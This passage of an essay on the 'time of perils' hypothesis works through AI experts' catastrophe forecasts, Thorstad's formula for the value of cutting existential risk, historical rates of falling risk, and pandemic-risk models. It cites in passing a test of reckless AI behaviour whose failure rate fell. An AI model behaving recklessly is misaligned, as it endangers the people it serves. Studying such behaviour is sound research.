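| 2031 to 2050 | 0.21% | 0.05% |
| 2051 to 2100 | 0.11% | 0.02% |

The median answers imply a modest fall in risk. With rapid progress, the risk stays level until 2050 and is then about half as high for the rest of the century. With slow progress, it rises and then falls, a little like a Kuznets curve. Both falls are less steep than the one Shulman expects once aligned AI is in charge of defence, though some of that drop could come after 2100 or be hidden in a 50-year average.

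Even this modest fall is uncertain, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers. If the median for 2100 had been 15% instead of 10%, the rate after 2050 would be 0.22% a year, and there would be no fall. Each figure is also the median of a separate set of answers, so the rates may not match any single expert's views.

The experts think rapid progress makes a catastrophe by 2100 five times as likely as slow progress does. Both optimists and pessimists on the panel said this is because faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. A forecast that ends in 2100 can't refute Trammell and Aschenbrenner's finding that faster growth usually lowers cumulative risk. In their simulation, stopping progress also improves a civilization's odds for more than 250 years. The forecast does suggest that experts doubt policy will adjust as quickly as the planner adjusts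 it in the simulation.

For smaller disasters, however, expert forecasts imply a roughly constant risk. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. If such an event happens, they expect even odds that it comes by 2035. Together these answers imply a hazard rate of roughly 4% a year both before and after 2035.

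A disaster of that size would leave nearly everyone alive to learn from it. Some of the forecasters expected such warnings to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Something similar happened in coal mining, where Congress gave inspectors much stronger powers only after the Farmington explosion.

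## How far and how fast risk would have to fall

If progress is rapid, the AI experts' median answers imply that the hazard rate would roughly halve this century. How much a fall of that size matters depends on how high the risk is now, how low it ends up and how long it takes to get there. *High risk, low reward* combines these quantities in one formula.

### What a short dangerous period is worth

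Thorstad gives every century that humanity survives the same value, v. Risk is r per century for N perilous centuries, and a lower figure, r_l, in every century after that. Somebody then cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves all later risks unchanged. The value of doing so is

f·v·[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f·r·(1 − r)^(N−1)·V_SAFE,

where V_SAFE is the expected value of a future that begins once the perils are over, or v(1 − r_l)/r_l. If the post-peril risk is 0.1% a century, V_SAFE is 999 centuries.

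The first term is always worth less than one century, so any large value has to come from the second. Suppose there are two perilous centuries with a 20% risk each, and somebody cuts this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%. That raises the chance of getting through this century by f·r, or two percentage points. Humanity then has an 80% chance of surviving the next century, so its chance of reaching safety rises by 1.6 points, from 64% to 65.6%. Multiplying that gain by 999 centuries gives about 16 centuries.

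If risk stayed at 20% for ever, the same action would be worth only a tenth of a century, exactly as it would if risk stayed at 2%. When risk is higher, a 10% cut is more likely to save civilization, but the future it saves is proportionally shorter.

Thorstad calculates the value of a 10% cut, in centuries of human life, for perilous periods of different lengths at 20% a century.

| Post-peril risk per century | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
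|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 27 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

(The paper's text gives 160 for two perilous centuries and a later risk of 0.1%, but both the formula and the paper's own table give 16.)

Making the post-peril risk ten times lower makes the second term about ten times larger, but each extra century of peril shrinks that term by a fifth, so about ten extra centuries cancel the gain. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, they have a 64% chance of surviving to enjoy a long life, and should spend heavily on improving that life. If it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time they have.

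Thorstad concludes that believing in high risk tends to weaken the case for reducing it, but in this formula that depends on N, the number of perilous centuries, because r(1 − r)^(N−1) is largest when r equals 1/N. If N is 2, a 10% cut in risk is worth about eight times as much when the risk is 20% as when it is 2%. If N is 20, it is worth only about a fifth as much, or a little more if we count the first term.

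### Between seven and eight halvings

A fall from 20% to 0.1% a century is a 200-fold drop, or about 7.6 halvings. The table shows how long that would take at the pace at which some dangers have fallen, and at the pace in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation. The last column assumes that existential risk starts at 20% a century and falls steadily at the pace shown.

| Pace | Time to halve | Time to fall 200-fold | Civilizations lost on the way |
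|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of death per flight, 1968–2022 | 9 years | 70 years | 3% |
| Death rate in a typical weather disaster, 1980–2016 | 10 years | 76 years | 3% |
| Deaths per American coal miner, 1907–2025 | 23 years | 170 years | 7% |
| Deaths per American worker, 1933–2024 | 25 years | 190 years | 8% |
| Yearly deaths in weather disasters, adjusted for population, 1960–2019 | 26 years | 200 years | 8% |
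| Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, after the peak | 170 years | 1,325 years | 43% |

If risk fell at any of the observed rates, the dangerous period would end within about two centuries. In the simulation it lasts more than 13 centuries, but most civilizations still survive because the risk is highest early on.

In the simulation, a 200-fold fall in risk takes about 800 years if γ, the curvature of utility, is 2 instead of 1.5, and about 5,600 years if γ is 1.1. If AI raises growth from 2% to 20% a year and policy keeps up, the fall takes about 130 years.

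### Why the observed paces may not carry over

None of these observed rates has fallen 200-fold. The death rates in coal mining and flying have fallen the most, by 37-fold and 39-fold, or a little over five halvings. A 200-fold fall would take two or three more halvings, and those might be harder, since people usually make the cheapest improvements first. At the pace the American workplace death rate has fallen since 2015, a 200-fold fall would take roughly 1,600 years.

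For an existential catastrophe, the total risk per year matters more than the risk per use. Expected deaths per year from flying halved only about every 27 years, and at that pace a 200-fold fall would take about 200 years, not 70. The failure rate in Anthropic's test of reckless behaviour fell at a pace that would produce a 200-fold drop in under eight months, even as the company judged that total risk was rising.

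Work and flying also became safer largely because people studied accidents, which they can't do with existential catastrophes. There is no record of how quickly people can reduce a risk by relying only on foresight, near misses and smaller disasters.

### A sudden drop instead of a slow decline

The argument that AI is a danger humanity passes through once doesn't depend on any of these rates continuing. If an aligned superintelligence can block most other threats, risk could fall by a factor of 200 or more within decades of its creation. N would then be 1 or 2 in Thorstad's formula, which is the left-hand edge of the table, where reducing risk is worth most.

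Such a drop could look gradual in forecasts if nobody knows when it will come. Suppose that a single transition carries a 50% risk of catastrophe, that nothing else is dangerous, and that the transition has a 10% chance of arriving in each century until it does. A forecaster would put the risk at 5% for the coming century, 2.6% for the century starting 1,000 years from now and 1.1% for the one starting 2,000 years from now, assuming humanity survives that long. The forecasts decline slowly, even though the actual risk would fall to zero as soon as humanity got through the transition. So the modest fall in the AI experts' forecasts doesn't rule out a steep fall in the risk itself.

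### How a small chance can dominate the average

Shulman's point that a small chance of safety can account for most of humanity's expected future also applies to the value of reducing risk. If risk is 20% per century, there might be a 1% chance that it drops to 0.1% after two centuries and a 99% chance that it never drops. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, would then add 16 centuries to humanity's expected future if risk later drops and 0.1 if it doesn't, or 0.26 on average.

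The value of the 10% cut grows quickly as later risk gets smaller. If risk drops to one in a million per century, the cut is worth 16,000 centuries, and a 1% chance of that drop raises the cut's expected value to about 160 centuries. Even a one-in-160,000 chance would double the value of the cut.

*Charting the precipice*, from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, quotes Shulman's view that humanity is more than 50% likely to reach a robustly safe state. Shulman adds that civilization's life expectancy is then almost as long, on a logarithmic scale, as if safety were certain. If each step on that scale is a factor of ten, a thousand centuries and a million centuries are three steps apart, and halving the probability of reaching safety shortens life expectancy by less than a third of a step.

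Thorstad accepts that even a one-in-a-million chance that the time of perils hypothesis is true could, on many assumptions, make reducing existential risk enormously valuable, but he replies that even a small chance needs an argument. The hypothesis implies that risk rose recently, will soon fall to almost nothing and will then stay there forever. Few quantities behave like that, so without a specific reason to expect it, he would give the hypothesis less than one chance in a million, and perhaps less than one in a billion. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that people have mostly asserted the hypothesis without a strong defence.

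He also thinks such a small chance leaves the case for reducing risk vulnerable to other doubts. Someone who gives the hypothesis one chance in 100,000 has already divided the expected benefit by 100,000. They may have to divide it again because they are unsure whether the future will be good, or whether multiplying tiny probabilities by huge values is the right way to decide.

Thorstad is right that the size of a benefit is no evidence that anyone will obtain it. But his very low starting probability applies to the hypothesis before anyone has offered a reason to believe it. The AI version comes with a reason, which he sets aside in the paper, so a fair estimate has to examine that reason step by step.

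Rethink Priorities lists 18 premises that the AI version may need. If each independently had a 75% chance of being true, the chance of all 18 being true would be 0.56%. At 50% each, it would be 0.00038%. The organisation thinks a low probability is reasonable, but warns against taking these figures literally. Some premises may not be necessary, and many are likely to be true or false together. For example, an AI able to solve every other existential risk would probably also be able to stop people from building a misaligned one.

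Many of the 18 also have nothing to do with whether risk falls. They concern how high it is today, whether future lives will be good, and how much future people matter. Only five deal directly with whether aligned AI would bring risk down and keep it there:

- It can deal with the other existential risks.
- It can stop misaligned AI.
- It stays aligned indefinitely.
- No bad actor ever controls it.
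- No unknown danger defeats it.

If each of the five has a 75% chance of holding, all five hold 24% of the time. At 50% each, that falls to 3%. These percentages are illustrative and apply only if somebody builds an aligned AI. But even 3% is thousands of times higher than Thorstad's starting figure, and in the example above it would raise the value of a 10% cut from 0.1 centuries to about 0.6.

A 3% chance of lasting safety may be enough to justify working on reducing AI risk, if one is willing to act on small probabilities, but it would be too low for us to expect the danger to pass.

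### The shape of the curve

In Thorstad's formula, risk stays constant throughout the perilous period and then drops abruptly. A gradual decline between the same two levels gives very different results. Suppose risk starts at 20% a century and reaches 0.1% about 13 centuries later. If it stays at 20% until then, 5.5% of civilizations reach safety, and a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth about 1.5 centuries. If it declines steadily at the simulation's pace, 57% reach safety and the same cut is worth about 12 centuries.

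*The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán's companion report for Rethink Priorities, compares four shapes. The table shows the value of lowering extinction risk by one ten-thousandth of its level for five years, measured in time lived in a world like today's. In the last column, the value of each year grows with the cube of time, as it might if people settled space in every direction at a constant speed.

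| Shape of the hazard curve | Every year worth the same | Value grows with the cube of time |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 4.4 hours | 4 months |
| Exponential decline | 4.6 hours | 7 months |
| Two perilous periods | 2.7 days | 44,000 years |
| One perilous period | 3.2 days | 55,000 years |

The assumption about growth matters far more than the shape, and Thorstad doubts that assumption. Demographers expect the world's population to shrink eventually, and a civilization would have to be unusually determined to expand to keep spreading in every direction for centuries.

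In this table, an exponential decline in risk is hardly better than constant risk, although a steady decline did well in the 13-century example. The outcome depends on whether risk falls before it has destroyed most civilizations. If risk starts at 20% a century and falls toward zero, 57% of civilizations survive when it halves every 170 years, about 10% when it halves every 730 years (as in the simulation with γ at 1.1), and about one in 600 when it halves every 2,000 years.

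A second perilous period, by contrast, lowers the value by less than a fifth. Muñoz Morán includes it because humanity might survive the dangers of AI and later face comparable ones. But if such periods keep recurring, they lower the value nearly as much as constant risk does. If one century carries a 20% risk and every later century carries 0.1%, humanity can expect to last about 800 more centuries. If every sixth century carries the 20% risk, it can expect to last about 24. Thorstad thinks recurring danger is the more natural expectation for anyone who doesn't rely on superintelligent AI, since today's dangerous technologies are unlikely to be the last.

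Sepulveda-Jimenez estimates the chance that civilization collapses beyond recovery within 1,000 years, using three kinds of model. The first includes a time of perils, the second has civilization move at random between phases with competing risks, and the third has a hazard that depends on how capability and governance develop. All three use the same forecasts of extinction by 2100. The median estimates range from about 1%, in a case where AI has already been aligned, to about 49%. This range is wider than the uncertainty within any one model, and nearly all of it comes from the choice of model structure.

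We can't work out the long-term risk from a forecast for this century alone. If the risk this century is 20%, the chance of a catastrophe within 1,000 years is about 21% if risk then drops to 0.1% a century, and about 89% if it stays constant.

Forecasters also disagree about how risk will change over time. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) studies a time of perils caused by engineered pathogens, not AI. He calculates the annual risk from a forecasting tournament in which subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record on short-term questions, estimated the chance of an engineered pandemic that kills more than 1% of humanity.

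| Yearly risk of such a pandemic | 2023–2030 | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.18% | 0.35% | 0.05% |
| Superforecasters | 0.04% | 0.06% | 0.05% |

The experts' answers rise to a peak and then fall to a seventh of that level, which is nearly three halvings. The superforecasters' answers barely change. Clancy calls this weak evidence because the changes are small compared with the disagreement within each group and only 14 of the experts specialised in biosecurity.

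In Clancy's basic model, the danger begins once science crosses some threshold and then stays at a fixed level. He estimates it would add 0.002 to 0.04 percentage points to each person's yearly chance of dying, or roughly 160,000 to 3.3 million expected deaths a year at today's population. The benefits of faster science to health and income outweigh this harm even at the higher estimate.

Considering extinction changes the result, because the experts' estimate of extinction risk is 140 times the superforecasters'. In one version of the model, using the experts' figures, speeding up science does more harm than good if humanity's future is worth more than 100 years of today's welfare. That threshold is vastly higher with the superforecasters' figures.
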